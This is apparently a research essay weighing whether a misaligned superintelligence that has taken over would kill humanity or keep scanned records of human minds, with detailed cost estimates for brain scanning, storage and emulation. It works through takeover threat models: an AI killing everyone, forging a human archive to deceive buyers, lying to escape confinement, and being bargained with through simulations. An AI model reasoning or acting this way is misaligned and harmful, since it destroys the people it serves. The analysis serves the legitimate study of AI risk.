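Soares expects readers to object that people haven't killed all the cows and horses. He answers that cows survive partly because nobody can yet turn their raw material into anything more useful than a cow. The number of horses fell dramatically after the car arrived, and the ones kept after they lost their economic use survived because some people like horses. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky make the same comparison in "But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?", on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that people would survive only if they were useful to the AI or if it cared about them, and that they couldn't stay useful, because the AI could get more out of their matter by rearranging it.

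All this assumes an AI that wants as much as it can get. Yudkowsky defends that assumption in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). He argues that if a company's AI escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another.

Soares gives good reasons to think that an indifferent AI wouldn't leave people alone, but the argument is about bodies. An AI could scan a brain and then burn the body, and it would have both the record and the energy. Whether it would keep the record depends on what storing it would take from the AI's other plans and whether the AI could expect anything in return.

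### What Soares allows

Soares conceded in the comments on his post that an AI might sell scans of people to aliens. He had left the possibility out because people who ask why an AI would kill them are usually wondering why it wouldn't ignore them, trade with them or care about them, not whether aliens would pay to put them in a zoo.

Other commenters thought the omission could mislead people who care more about staying alive than about who controls distant galaxies. In another exchange, Soares was somewhat persuaded and considered adding footnotes about it. He guessed there that most people would end up dead, apart from any copies that distant aliens bought, and said he wasn't sure he would put his confidence above 90%.

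Soares returned to the subject in a reply to *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He read Greenblatt as giving the sale of backups a probability above 50%, which he thought too high for something so specific. He also expected most versions of it to include a step that most people would call death. For example, an alien buyer might start a person's copy billions of years later, or distort the person's mind first. Soares was happy to acknowledge the possibility, but concluded that it was too exotic, and too much like death, to need a caveat in every explanation of the basic danger. Yudkowsky has likewise said that he sometimes mentions the chance of being stored and sold to aliens a billion years later.

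Both writers are among the best-known defenders of the view that AI would kill everyone, but neither claims that it would keep nothing. That stronger claim needs other arguments.

### A tiny share or a whole galaxy

A commenter on Greenblatt's post thinks his argument from tiny shares is mistaken, because wanting something slightly doesn't mean giving it a small share of one's resources. If preserving the Earth means giving up one galaxy, the AI loses a hundred billion stars, however many other galaxies it has. The commenter compares this to buying fruit. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than filling 1% of the pantry with apples. Even if they like some variety, they might buy only their five favourite fruits, which wouldn't include apples.

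The same commenter imagines an AI that decides what to make out of each galaxy, with a preserved Earth as one option. If it chose in a single step, with some randomness, it might occasionally pick the Earth. But a plan with many steps would give it many chances to switch to something it wanted more. An AI with a 90% chance of sticking to the plan at each of 100 steps would finish it about once in 38,000 attempts.

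Greenblatt replied that he meant a share the AI would set aside however rich it became. He conceded that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to spare anyone. But he pointed out that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. The commenter answered that this describes humans well but not AIs trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding a system for what it does). Another commenter thought that so much indifference to scale would weaken a superintelligence's abilities, but none of these claims can be tested on a superintelligence yet because none exists.

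The dispute matters less for records than for living people. One commenter estimated that the matter needed to support one living person could instead do as much computing in one second as all of today's computers would do in three billion years. The estimate allows each person eight tonnes, a hundred times their body weight, and uses what the commenter considers a plausible lower bound on how much computing an AI could get from a kilogram of matter. Eight billion people would then need 64 billion tonnes. An archive of them all would weigh tonnes, or perhaps millions of tonnes if the AI stored it inefficiently. Keeping it would still have to be a better use of that matter than building more computers, but the loss would be tiny even in absolute terms.

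The delay is more serious. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who disagreed with Soares in the comments, guessed that keeping the Earth fit for people would slow the AI by closer to a month than a year. Suppose scanning everyone delayed its expansion by a month. If a galaxy drifts out of reach every three years or so, the AI would lose a thirty-sixth of a galaxy, or nearly three billion stars. An AI that thought it had a 1% chance of selling the archive, and counted every star equally, would want almost three galaxies in return. If it could scan people while its factories kept growing, and lost only a day, it would want about a tenth of a galaxy.

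Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. When AIs are racing each other, a few days make little difference to the total they get, but they can give one AI a much larger share. An AI in that race might not stop to scan anybody.

Counting in stars doesn't always favour destroying the minds, though. In the discussion of Turchin's argument for preserving people, a commenter objected that a galaxy-sized AI could do far more with the matter people need than a smaller one could. Turchin agreed, but thought the extra matter would rarely change the AI's fate. In his view, the AI should preserve people to avoid a small risk to its own survival, and an AI that owns more would lose more if it were destroyed.

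Turchin's figures imply a 1% chance that a meeting with aliens would turn out badly for the AI because it hadn't preserved people. That is an expected loss of 40 million of the four billion galaxies within reach, compared with the thirty-sixth of a galaxy lost in a month. Making the archive would be worthwhile at any chance above one in 144 billion. So the peach argument holds for an AI that is slightly fond of people, or that hopes for a modest sale, but not for one that fears losing everything. However, it's hard to believe anyone could estimate a chance that small, or know that keeping people would lower the risk rather than raise it.

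### Substitutes for real people

An AI might have a use for humans without needing the ones alive now. Soares argues that once it can turn a person's atoms into a better trading partner, or into a drone that needs no payment, it has no reason to trade with the person. An AI might also care a little about something like humans, but he thinks it would probably find that existing people weren't the best possible version of that thing, and would build an optimised facsimile instead. He doesn't count that as survival. Another writer in the same debate suggests that an AI descended from language models might prefer beings that are better than people at producing internet text, though he calls this very speculative.

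The argument applied to the archive is that an AI could keep genomes, the internet and a good general understanding of psychology, and make up people whenever it wanted them. But making up a plausible person is much easier than recovering a particular one. Soares gives a useful comparison when discussing whether distant civilisations could work out which AIs to bargain with. It is easy to describe a plausible arrangement of the gas in a chamber, but far harder to find one that really came from gas squeezed into one corner long ago.

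A capable AI could invent a convincing woman born in Lagos in 1990, but the real woman would be only one of many possible women who fit the surviving evidence. Each yes-or-no fact the evidence left open would double the number of candidates, so a hundred such facts would leave about 10^30.

An AI that wanted to know how human brains work, or an alien who wanted humans for a zoo, could probably make do with invented people. But a buyer who wanted the people of 2030 back would need the real ones, and a historian who questioned invented witnesses would learn only what the AI had put into them.

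Even that buyer might not be able to tell a real archive from a forged one. The AI could destroy everyone, invent eight billion people with matching memories and claim to have scanned them. Soares describes the same weakness in a different bargain, in which people release an AI from confinement in return for a share of the universe. If they would release a lying AI as readily as an honest one, the AI gets more by lying. Likewise, a buyer who would trade as much for a forged archive as for a real one gives the AI no reason to keep the real one.

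Before it destroyed the originals, the AI would have to be confident that forged records would fool buyers it knew nothing about. The buyers might be as capable as the AI or more so, and might examine its own memory as well as the archive. Real records would agree with one another about every street and conversation because the people had lived in the same world. A forger would have to make all those details consistent without knowing how closely anyone would check.

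Good substitutes are also a better argument for a small archive than for none. *An appeal to AI superintelligence*, an essay that argues against preserving humanity, concedes that some of the usual reasons for preserving it are valid, but only as reasons to keep far fewer humans than are alive now. An AI that agreed might scan a few thousand people and invent the rest, and the people it didn't scan would be no better off than if it had kept nothing.

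### The archive as a danger to its owner

The second reason Soares gives for an AI to kill people, that they might build another superintelligence, doesn't apply to stored minds. A mind that isn't running can't write code or plan sabotage. Storing everyone would be as safe as killing them for an AI worried about human rivals, as long as nobody ran the records.

Some commenters on his post doubted that even living people would pose much danger. One thought that several superintelligent guards for each person would take few resources compared with the person's food and energy. Others suggested that the AI could confiscate people's computers or wreck their technology, since eight billion people with Stone Age technology wouldn't build a superintelligence soon. Christiano thought that a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of serious trouble from humanity well below one in a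 billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

The AI might still worry about theft. The archive would include the engineers who trained it, and they might remember how its early versions worked and where they failed. A rival AI that stole the records could run those engineers and question them. The rival could also run people who had seen the takeover, as witnesses for any alien who cared how humans had been treated. If the AI had hoped to sell the minds, the rival could sell copies for less, and if the AI was fond of them, the rival could threaten to hurt them.

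In the invented example from the case for storage, keeping an archive was worth 39 units more than destroying it. With a 1% chance of theft, destroying the archive would be better if a theft did more than 3,900 units of harm, nearly four times what it took to run everyone. A theft could do that much harm in a long conflict between equals. But a thief who could reach the archive could probably reach the AI's own code and plans as well, which would be much more useful for attacking it. The AI could also encrypt the records and hide the key somewhere else, or delete only the records of the few thousand people who knew something dangerous.

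Greenblatt points out that the more rogue AIs there are, the more likely it is that one of them would gain from killing huge numbers of people. However, only one AI has to want an archive of human minds for one to exist. That AI would have to finish scanning people before another started killing them, or reach the bodies soon after.

### Opposing small chances

Apart from fondness for people, most motives for storing minds depend on some future agent rewarding it. A commenter on Greenblatt's post compares this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs anything they give up. A standard objection is that there could be many gods who want different things. The commenter uses it to argue that trade wouldn't necessarily lead an AI to keep people alive and free, because some buyers might prefer them in storage.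 Taken further, the objection also weakens the case for storage, because some agents might punish an AI for keeping records at all.

Greenblatt says some buyers may not want AIs to do things to people that those people consider as bad as death. Many people would consider being scanned without consent that bad. Other agents might care most about preventing suffering, and might see eight billion records as eight billion people whom someone could one day run and torture. Turchin says an AI aligned with negative utilitarians, who give priority to reducing suffering, would kill everyone.

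The AI's own small motives could conflict as well. The commenter who wrote about peaches argues that if faint wishes count, so do faint wishes to save the ecosystem or make the Earth beautiful, which an AI might pursue in ways that killed everyone. Greenblatt estimates about an 8% chance that active motives to kill cause many deaths, and about a 4% chance that they cause extinction. Many of these motives are compatible with storage, because an AI could rebuild the Earth however it liked and still keep everyone's mind stored.

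Possible rewards and punishments cancel out only if they are equally likely and equally large, and there is some reason to expect more reward than punishment. Greenblatt would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted something for humans nearly as bad as killing them. Christiano notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that most societies would spend far more on preserving the environment, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Both generalise from humans, and the commenter who mentioned Pascal thinks powerful aliens might respect people's wishes only about as much as people respect the wishes of trees.

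An agent who objected to scanning people without consent would presumably object to killing them too, so an AI that killed everyone and kept nothing would still anger that agent. The AI would have a reason to keep nothing only if some agent thought storing people was worse than killing them. Agents who care most about suffering might think so.

Suppose that, besides the 1% chance of a use worth 5,000 units, there is a 1% chance of meeting an agent like that, who would do 5,000 units of harm to an AI with an archive. If the AI had warning, it could delete the records before the meeting, and storing them would still be worth 39 units on average. It could not recover deleted records if a buyer turned up later. But if the agent arrived without warning, or punished the AI for ever having made the archive, the average would fall to −11 and the AI would do better to store nobody.

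## What it costs to make, keep and run a record

The worked example used made-up numbers, with 1 unit of resources for making and keeping an archive of every human mind and 1,000 for running everyone. Neuroscientists have measured some of the real numbers, and simple arithmetic gives rough values for others. These all assume the tools of the mid-2020s, and an AI that could take over the world would have better ones, so the ratios between the numbers are more useful than the numbers themselves.

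### Scanning one brain

In 1979 Francis Crick gave the exact wiring diagram of a cubic millimetre of brain as an example of something scientists should not bother asking for. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, came close to producing one. They recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while a mouse watched film clips, then removed the tissue and cut it into 27,972 slices, each about 40 nanometres thick. People watched the cutting machine around the clock for twelve days, ready to stop it if it was about to lose several slices in a row. Five electron microscopes then took about six months to image the slices, producing 2 petabytes (2 million gigabytes) of images. In these, software found more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another.

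A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres. At the same rate, its images would fill 2.4 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a million petabytes), and the five microscopes would need 600,000 years to take them. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 2 to 2.8 zettabytes by counting the cubes 10 nanometres across that fit into a brain. They also cite an estimate of about 16 zettabytes for all the digital storage in the world in 2025, so the raw images of one brain would take up between an eighth and a sixth of it. Software can shrink such images up to 128-fold without harming the later reconstruction, which would reduce one brain to about 20 exabytes (an exabyte is a thousand petabytes). That is still more than most large data centres can hold.

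The newest electron microscopes use 91 beams at once and are several times faster. Even so, imaging one human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 microscopes, according to an estimate that Zanichelli and colleagues repeat. Viren Jain, who works on brain mapping at Google, says in the company's *Mouse brain research is helping us better understand human minds* that mapping a whole human brain now "might take billions of dollars and hundreds of years".

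Software then has to trace each nerve fibre through the images to make a map. A fibre one millimetre long can cross 50,000 images, so even a rare mistake by the software will break it or join it to the wrong cell, and people have to correct the mistakes by hand. In a cubic millimetre of human cortex imaged earlier, experts spent more than three and a half hours on each neuron. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* scales this up to a whole brain and estimates roughly 300 billion hours of work, or a year's work for 150 million people.

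Proofreading has therefore dominated the cost estimates. According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, the Wellcome Trust expected in 2023 that imaging the 70 million neurons of a mouse would cost $200–300 million and human proofreading another $7–21 billion. E11 Bio (2024) wrote that, with the electron microscopy of the time, a single mouse brain would cost more than the Human Genome Project. E11 Bio develops a competing method, so it has an interest in that comparison, but its statement is consistent with the Wellcome figures.

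Proofreading is also the cost that is falling fastest. A recent AI system, PATHFINDER, reportedly makes proofreaders 84 times as productive on high-quality images. If that held for a whole mouse brain, the Wellcome figure for proofreading would drop to between $80 million and $250 million, no more than the cost of the images. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows the total cost per neuron falling from about $16,000 in 1986 towards $1 by 2030. It puts the budget for a complete human wiring diagram at $100 billion, which roughly matches $1 for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons. But $1 is a projection. Recent work on young zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron, and at that rate one human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

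Scanning eight billion people at $100 billion each would cost about seven million years of the world's present economic output. An AI wouldn't pay wages, and it might invent new kinds of scanner. Even so, the cost is so high that the AI would need an entirely different technology to scan everyone in a month, or some way to postpone the scanning.

### Holding a brain until it can be scanned

Chemical fixation delays decay. Glutaraldehyde, which Nectome pumps through the blood vessels, is a small molecule with a reactive group at each end. One end bonds to a protein and the other to a neighbouring protein. Billions of these bonds turn the inside of each cell and the spaces around it into a fixed mesh, which also traps the enzymes that would normally start digesting a dead cell. The smallest blood vessels run close to nearly every neuron, so a fluid that reaches them all can fix the whole brain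 within minutes.

Neuroscientists fix brains before nearly all structural imaging, and an AI might do so for the same reason. Someone recording a living brain has to work at the brain's own speed, in a living animal. Once the tissue is fixed, researchers can slice and image it over as long a time as they like, as Zanichelli and colleagues point out. Bae and colleagues took six months. That is good evidence that fixed tissue keeps its fine structure for months, but it doesn't show whether the structure would last a million years.

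The amount of material would be trivial for an industrial civilisation. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, so eight billion would weigh about 11 million tonnes, which fewer than 40 supertankers could carry. Packed together, the brains would fill a cube about 220 metres on a side.

Researchers can also learn more from a fixed brain than from a set of images. Electron microscope images show the shapes of cells but very little about which molecules they contain, and neuroscientists suspect that some of those molecules are needed to work out how a neuron behaves. Antibodies that stick to particular proteins can reveal some of them in fixed tissue, but slicing and imaging a brain uses up the tissue. An AI that did not yet know which details an emulation required would do better to fix everybody's brain, practise on a few thousand and leave the rest alone until it knew what to look for.

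### The delay

For an AI that wanted to spread through space as early as possible, the main drawback of making an archive might be the delay. Greenblatt guesses that keeping people physically alive would slow an AI's industrial expansion by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. He gives no separate estimate for scanning but expects it to take about as long. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he imagines the AI building at full speed until it has enough industry to construct shelters, pausing whatever would kill people while it moves them in, and then resuming construction.

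A commenter doubted that the delay would be so short, because an AI that had to spare the Earth might need to start building its large solar collectors on the Moon or Mercury, where progress would be slower. Greenblatt thinks that leaving the Earth undamaged would delay the AI by less than three years, and probably less than one. If the AI loses about one galaxy for every three years of delay, a one-year delay would lose it about a third of a galaxy.

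An AI could plausibly move people within a month, but not scan them that quickly with anything like present equipment. If scanning one brain takes 30,000 microscopes ten years, finishing in a month would take 3.6 million microscopes per person.

But the AI could fix people's brains first and scan them later, while its factories grew. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* says that chemical preparation for scanning takes several weeks however much equipment there is. Those weeks would not delay anything either, because an AI could prepare any number of fixed brains at once. If finding each person and fixing their brain took one robot an hour, 11 million robots could get through everybody in a month, and 330 million could do it in a day. *AI 2027* imagines an AI with far more industry than this would need by the time it kills everyone.

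The timing of deaths would be a harder problem. Fixation has to start within minutes of the heart stopping, and in *AI 2027* most people die within hours of one another. To preserve their brains, the AI would need nearly one robot per person, all in position beforehand and in plain view of the people it was about to kill. With eleven million robots, it would have to take people a few at a time over a month, after making sure nobody could resist. So an archive is easier to make if the AI has already won than if it needs surprise and mass death to win.

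An AI that was still small could keep people alive and wait, as Turchin suggested. If its workforce doubled every month, fixing everybody after ten months would take about a thousandth of the share of the workforce that it would take at the start. The AI would lose little by waiting, as long as its factories were still too small to threaten anyone.

All of this assumes that fixed tissue is enough. If an emulation also needs a recording of the living brain, the AI can't put off making that recording. Zanichelli and colleagues think that recording every neuron in a human brain is out of reach, perhaps permanently, because methods that see single neurons cannot cover the whole brain. They hope to learn from small animals how to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules, and then apply those rules to larger brains. If an AI learned the rules, fixation would take it about a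 month at most. If it did not, and had to record each person for just one day, it would need to run 270 million recording machines for a month, and nobody knows how to build one.

### How much data a person makes

The size of a record depends on what it has to contain, and the estimates differ by a factor of many billions.

The smallest estimate of a record's size is based on what people do. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister calculated in 2024 that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information a second, whether the person is typing, speaking or playing a video game. Eighty years of that comes to about 3 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Such a record would be a perfect diary, which an AI could use to simulate the person but not to emulate them.

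The middle estimate is for storing the strength of every synapse. In 2015 Thomas Bartol and colleagues measured synapses in a rat's hippocampus, a brain region essential for memory, and found that they came in about 26 distinguishable sizes. Recording which of 26 sizes a synapse has takes 4.7 bits. If a person has 10^14 synapses and the size of each one determines its strength, then storing all the strengths takes 59 terabytes.

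That figure is too low for two reasons. Estimates of the number of synapses in a human brain run from 10^14 to 10^15, and the best count, for the outer layer of the brain alone, is 1.64 × 10^14. The other reason is that a list of strengths doesn't say which neurons the synapses join. Picking out one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits, eight times as much as the strength. With addresses included, 10^14 synapses need about 520 terabytes and 10^15 need about 5 petabytes. (Most connections are local, so a clever code could shorten the addresses.)

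Zanichelli and colleagues give figures in the same range. They allow 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory for each neuron in a simulated mouse. At that rate, a simulated human would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes.

The largest storage estimates assume that a record must capture very fine detail. In their 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail, from a rough model of the brain's regions down to the quantum behaviour of its particles. They estimated that a network of spiking neurons would need about 10 petabytes of memory. A model that also followed the chemistry inside each part of a cell would need about an exabyte, and one that followed individual molecules would need 10^26 bytes for a single person. Nobody knows which level is necessary. Most neuroscientists who work on the problem are betting that one of the less detailed levels will be enough,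 partly because they have no hope of reaching the others.

A petabyte per person is a reasonable middle value if the levels that need less storage are enough. Records of eight billion people would then take up 8 yottabytes, close to the "few yotta bytes" that a forum commenter suggested keeping in cold storage.

The archive's weight depends on the storage medium. Yaniv Erlich and Dina Zielinski showed in 2017 that they could store data in DNA at 215 petabytes per gram. At that density a yottabyte weighs about 4.7 tonnes, and the archive of 8 yottabytes weighs 37 tonnes, less than a loaded lorry. On ordinary hard drives that hold 30 terabytes and weigh 700 grams, one yottabyte would weigh 23 million tonnes, which is still a small fraction of the mass of a small mountain.

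A very detailed record would weigh more than a fixed brain. At the DNA density, a record of about 300 exabytes would weigh 1.4 kilograms, as much as the brain it came from. The raw images of one brain, at 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, would weigh 9 to 13 kilograms, and a record of every molecule would weigh more than 400 tonnes. If an AI thought it might need such fine detail, keeping the brain itself would be the most compact way to store it.

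### Running a mind

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating one mouse neuron takes between 0.3 million and 4 million arithmetical operations a second, depending on how much of the neuron's internal structure the model includes. At the same rate per neuron, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would need between 2.6 × 10^16 and 3.4 × 10^17 operations a second. The most efficient supercomputers of 2025 perform about 70 billion operations a second for each watt, so a machine that matched them and used every operation for the simulation would draw roughly 400 kilowatts to 5 megawatts to run one person at normal speed. A human brain uses about 20 watts.

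Real simulations fall far short of this. The largest that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, the Digital Twin Brain of Lu and colleagues, has 86 billion very simple neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, less than half the lowest estimate of the synapse count in a real brain. It ran on about 14,000 graphics chips and took between 65 and 119 seconds to simulate each second of brain time. If each chip drew 300 watts, each simulated second used between 270 and 500 megajoules. At that efficiency, running the simulation in real time would take the output of a large power station.

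Much of the waste comes from memory. Zanichelli and colleagues note that a single modern graphics chip can do the arithmetic for a mouse brain but has far too little memory to hold one. A human emulation of 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes would fill the memory of 4,500 to 9,000 of the biggest chips. It would occupy those chips at any speed, so an AI would save little by running people slowly, but a great deal by running them in short, fast bursts and keeping them on tape in between.

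The estimates also depend on how faithful the emulation must be. Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that between 10^13 and 10^17 operations a second would probably be enough for a machine to do the same tasks as a human brain, but copying how one particular brain does them could take more. Sandberg and Bostrom put a network of spiking neurons at 10^18 operations a second and a model of the electrical activity in every branch of every neuron at 10^22. Running the second model on 2025 hardware would take 140 gigawatts per person, about 4% of the electricity the world generates. They put the memory for both models at 10 petabytes, so moving from the first to the second makes a mind ten thousand times more expensive to run but no more expensive to store.

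Running all eight billion people on 400 kilowatts to 5 megawatts each would take between 2% and 23% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. That is a noticeable share for an AI confined to the Earth, but an AI that had enclosed the Sun would need at most a ten-billionth of the Sun's power. This arithmetic is the basis for Greenblatt's view that running people would be a burden for the first few decades and negligible afterwards.

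### The least energy that physics allows

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature of the surroundings. A bit has two possible states before the erasure and only one after. Under the laws of physics, the total number of possible states cannot shrink, so the surroundings have to take up the difference as heat. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10^-21 joules.

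The principle puts no price on holding a bit. A pebble that marks 1 by lying on the left of a groove and 0 by lying on the right will stay where it is without any supply of energy. The only upkeep that nobody can avoid is repair: when something knocks a pebble across, putting it right means getting rid of the information about the error, and that has the Landauer cost. (How often a record would need repair over very long times is a separate question.)

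At the Landauer limit, wiping and rewriting the whole 8-yottabyte archive once would take about 180 kilojoules, as much as a kettle uses in a minute and a half. A running emulation erases bits constantly. If each arithmetical operation erases 64 of them, one person needs at least 5 to 60 milliwatts, and eight billion people need between 40 and 500 megawatts, which one power station could supply. A computer that rarely erased anything could use even less. With the best possible machines, running one person for a year would take billions of times as much energy as rewriting that person's record once, which supports the commenter who said that paused uploads are cheaper. The amount of energy would still be tiny, which supports Greenblatt's claim that running some of them costs next to nothing.

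An AI probably wouldn't get more computing out of its energy by keeping human minds in storage until the universe is colder. The Landauer limit falls with temperature, and in 2017 Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković argued that a civilisation that saved its energy until the far future could do about 10^30 times as much computing with it. They offered this as a possible reason why no aliens are visible. Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that this is true only if a computer can dump its waste nowhere but the background radiation of space. The universe today is full of other things that are far from equilibrium, and a computer can use these to absorb its errors, one bit for one bit. That rate doesn't improve as the universe cools, so there is nothing to gain by waiting. Their reply, which includes an explicit model of the effect, seems right. If so,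 an AI that expects to run human minds eventually needs some other reason to leave them in storage.

### Storing compared with running

Storing and running a record are easiest to compare by the energy they use. Suppose that an AI keeps one person's petabyte on magnetic tape, with a drive that reads or writes 400 megabytes a second and draws 50 watts. Writing the record takes 29 days of drive time and about 35 kilowatt-hours. If the AI copies it to fresh tape every ten years, reading the old tape and writing the new one, a thousand years of storage takes about 7,000 kilowatt-hours. Writing records for eight billion people in the first year would use about 1% of the electricity the world now generates in a year.

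On 2025 computers, running a record takes between 100,000 and 1.3 million times as much energy as storing it over the first year, and between 500,000 and 6 million times as much over a thousand years. The ratio rises because the first year of storage includes writing the record, which takes 35 kilowatt-hours, while storage over a thousand years averages about 7 kilowatt-hours a year. If computers were as efficient as the human brain and tape did not improve, running a record would still take 5 times as much energy as storing it over the first year and 25 times as much over a thousand years.

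Including the energy used to make the record changes this comparison. If each of the 30,000 microscopes draws 10 kilowatts, scanning one brain takes about 26 billion kilowatt-hours. The same energy would run that person for 600 to 7,500 years on 2025 computers. With present tools, running a scanned person for a whole lifetime would add 1% to 13% to the energy already used for the scan. To reach the worked example's ratio of 1,000, the AI would have to run each person for 600,000 to 7.5 million years.

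Better scanners would lower the cost of making a record and better computers would lower the cost of running it, but nobody knows which would improve faster. An AI that chemically fixed brains and never scanned them would avoid both costs. The energy rows in the table assume a one-petabyte record and the tape and computers described above.

| | One person | Eight billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning, 2025 microscopes | 300,000 microscope-years | 2.4 × 10^15 microscope-years |
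| Scanning, at a projected $1 per neuron | $86 billion | $7 × 10^20 |
| Fixed brain, not scanned | 1.4 kg | 11 million tonnes |
| Record of behaviour only | 3 gigabytes | 25 exabytes (120 g of DNA) |
| Record of synapse strengths only | 59 terabytes | 0.5 yottabytes (2.2 tonnes of DNA) |
| Record for an emulation, middle value | 1 petabyte | 8 yottabytes (37 tonnes of DNA) |
| Storing for a year | 35 kWh | 280 TWh |
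| Storing for a thousand years | 7,000 kWh | 56,000 TWh |
| Running for a year | 3.5–44 million kWh | 28–350 million TWh |
| Running for a thousand years | 3.5–44 billion kWh | 28–350 billion TWh |

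## What the records could be used for, and how many are needed

Storing a record takes so few resources that almost any real prospect of using it would justify keeping it. But *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a technologically mature superintelligence would have no instrumental use for humanity's future, meaning that keeping people would not help it get anything else it wanted. The post adds that this would at least remove one reason to make humans suffer, since people treat factory-farmed animals badly because the animals yield something useful.

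Five uses for the records come up repeatedly in other writers' work. For each, it matters whether the AI would need the actual people of the 2030s or could use any humans, and whether it would ever have to run the stored minds.

### Sale to alien civilisations

An AI hoping to make the sale that Harms, Soares and several forum commenters describe might have to wait a long time. In 2021, Robin Hanson and colleagues modelled how fast-expanding civilisations would spread and estimated that Earth's descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

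How many minds the AI needs to store depends on the buyer. A zoo might want a few thousand humans of any kind, while a buyer who felt sorry for the dead would want all of them. The AI wouldn't have to run any of the minds to sell them to either buyer.

Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, suggests that preserved humans could also help the AI in negotiations with aliens. Stored minds seem poorly suited to this. If the aliens wanted to know how the AI treated beings weaker than itself, an archive would show that it had killed its makers and kept the data, so living people would be better evidence of good treatment.

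### Reward from simulators

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), David Matolcsi develops an idea he traces to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. If people build a superintelligence that shares their goals, and their descendants spread through the universe, Matolcsi wants some of those descendants to run many simulations of societies that are about to build advanced AI. When a misaligned AI takes over inside a simulation, the simulators watch what it does. If it stops other dangerous AIs from appearing, and rewrites its own code so that it will leave people free on Earth for at least a billion years, they give it ten planets in the real universe. If it doesn't, they give it at most a server to run on. An AI that has just taken over a world can't tell whether it is in one of these simulations, so it has a reason to behave well.

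Matolcsi considers this equivalent to acausal trade but easier to think about. In effect, people in worlds where alignment succeeded reward AIs in worlds where it failed. Greenblatt mentions simulations as a way to reach AIs that care only about what their own actions cause and would ignore a purely acausal offer.

Matolcsi would give the AI the full ten planets for leaving people alone, and less in proportion to the number it killed during the takeover. He would still give two for leaving some population permanently alive and free. He would also give two if the AI killed everyone but saved uploads and ran them, provided that the uploads had experiences like those of physical people, but he offers nothing for records that nobody runs.

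With those rewards, an AI that wanted only planets might choose to run uploads. Leaving people alone loses it one planet, the Earth, if the world is real, and gains it ten if the world is a simulation. If the chance of simulation is one in ten, leaving people alone gains it 0.1 of a planet on average, while killing them and running the uploads gains it 0.2, ignoring any delay and the small amount of resources the uploads would use. If the chance is one in a hundred, leaving people alone loses it 0.89 of a planet on average, while running the uploads still gains it 0.02. Leaving people alone gains it more only if the chance is above one in nine.

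Matolcsi's offer also requires the AI to commit itself before it becomes much smarter and before it starts testing whether its world is simulated. An AI that stored everyone and put off the decision until it knew more would break this condition. In the worked example from the two earlier sections, all the gain from storage came from learning before choosing, so an AI could not get that gain and also qualify for the offer.

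One of Soares's objections is that humanity's success or failure may already be nearly settled, so that worlds like this one in which people succeed are extremely rare. If success depended on winning 75 coin-flips, he reckons, the successful worlds could hardly get a single star for the others even if they gave up everything they had. His arithmetic is right, since 75 coin-flips are all won about once in 4 × 10^22 tries and only about 4 × 10^20 stars are within reach. Matolcsi doubts that the odds are nearly that bad, and sees no reason to calculate them from today's position instead of the position 200 years ago. Soares also thinks the successful people might prefer to use the planets for something else. Matolcsi replies that a few volunteers would be enough, and that he intends to be one.

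He says he wrote the post mainly to give a future AI evidence that somebody intends to pay. Turchin also addresses his essay to AIs and hopes it will change what they do. Both writers therefore have a reason to present the AI's prospects favourably, though neither hides that reason.

### Predicting other evolved species

An AI that expected to meet aliens would want to know how often evolution produces intelligent species, what they tend to want and what sort of AIs they build. Humans are its only example. One possible use of people that Turchin lists is putting them in simulations of history, which the AI might need to work out why no aliens are visible.

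An AI would learn little more about intelligent species in general from eight billion human records than from 100, because they all describe one species. Suppose that some trait, such as readiness to go to war, varies as much between intelligent species as it does between individual people, and that each variance is 1. If the AI judged the typical species by a single human, its error would have a variance of 2, half from differences between species and half from differences between people. Studying 100 people would cut the second part to 0.01, and studying everybody would cut it almost to nothing, but the first part would stay at 1. The AI might learn more from records of chimpanzees or octopuses than from those of another billion humans.

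Simulating history might involve running a great many minds, since it needs whole societies and the AI might want to repeat it with different starting conditions. But the AI could use invented people instead of the recorded ones. The simulations might also be unpleasant for the people in them. A commenter on *An appeal to AI superintelligence* worries that urging AIs to preserve humanity for strategic reasons trades a risk of extinction for a risk of suffering, since none of those reasons clearly encourages an AI to give people lives worth living.

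### Insurance against error and loss

Turchin advises AIs to avoid irreversible changes because they may come to regret them. He recommends preserving the whole Earth because knowledge helps an AI survive and nobody can know in advance which knowledge will be critical. If an AI has to kill humanity, he asks it to freeze people's brains, or at least scan them, so that it could reconstruct people if it later found new uses for them.

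He thinks the information would fit into several milligrams of advanced computing material, which could hold exabytes. At the last section's figure of a petabyte per person, an exabyte would hold the records of a thousand people, so this would be enough for a good sample but far too little for everyone.

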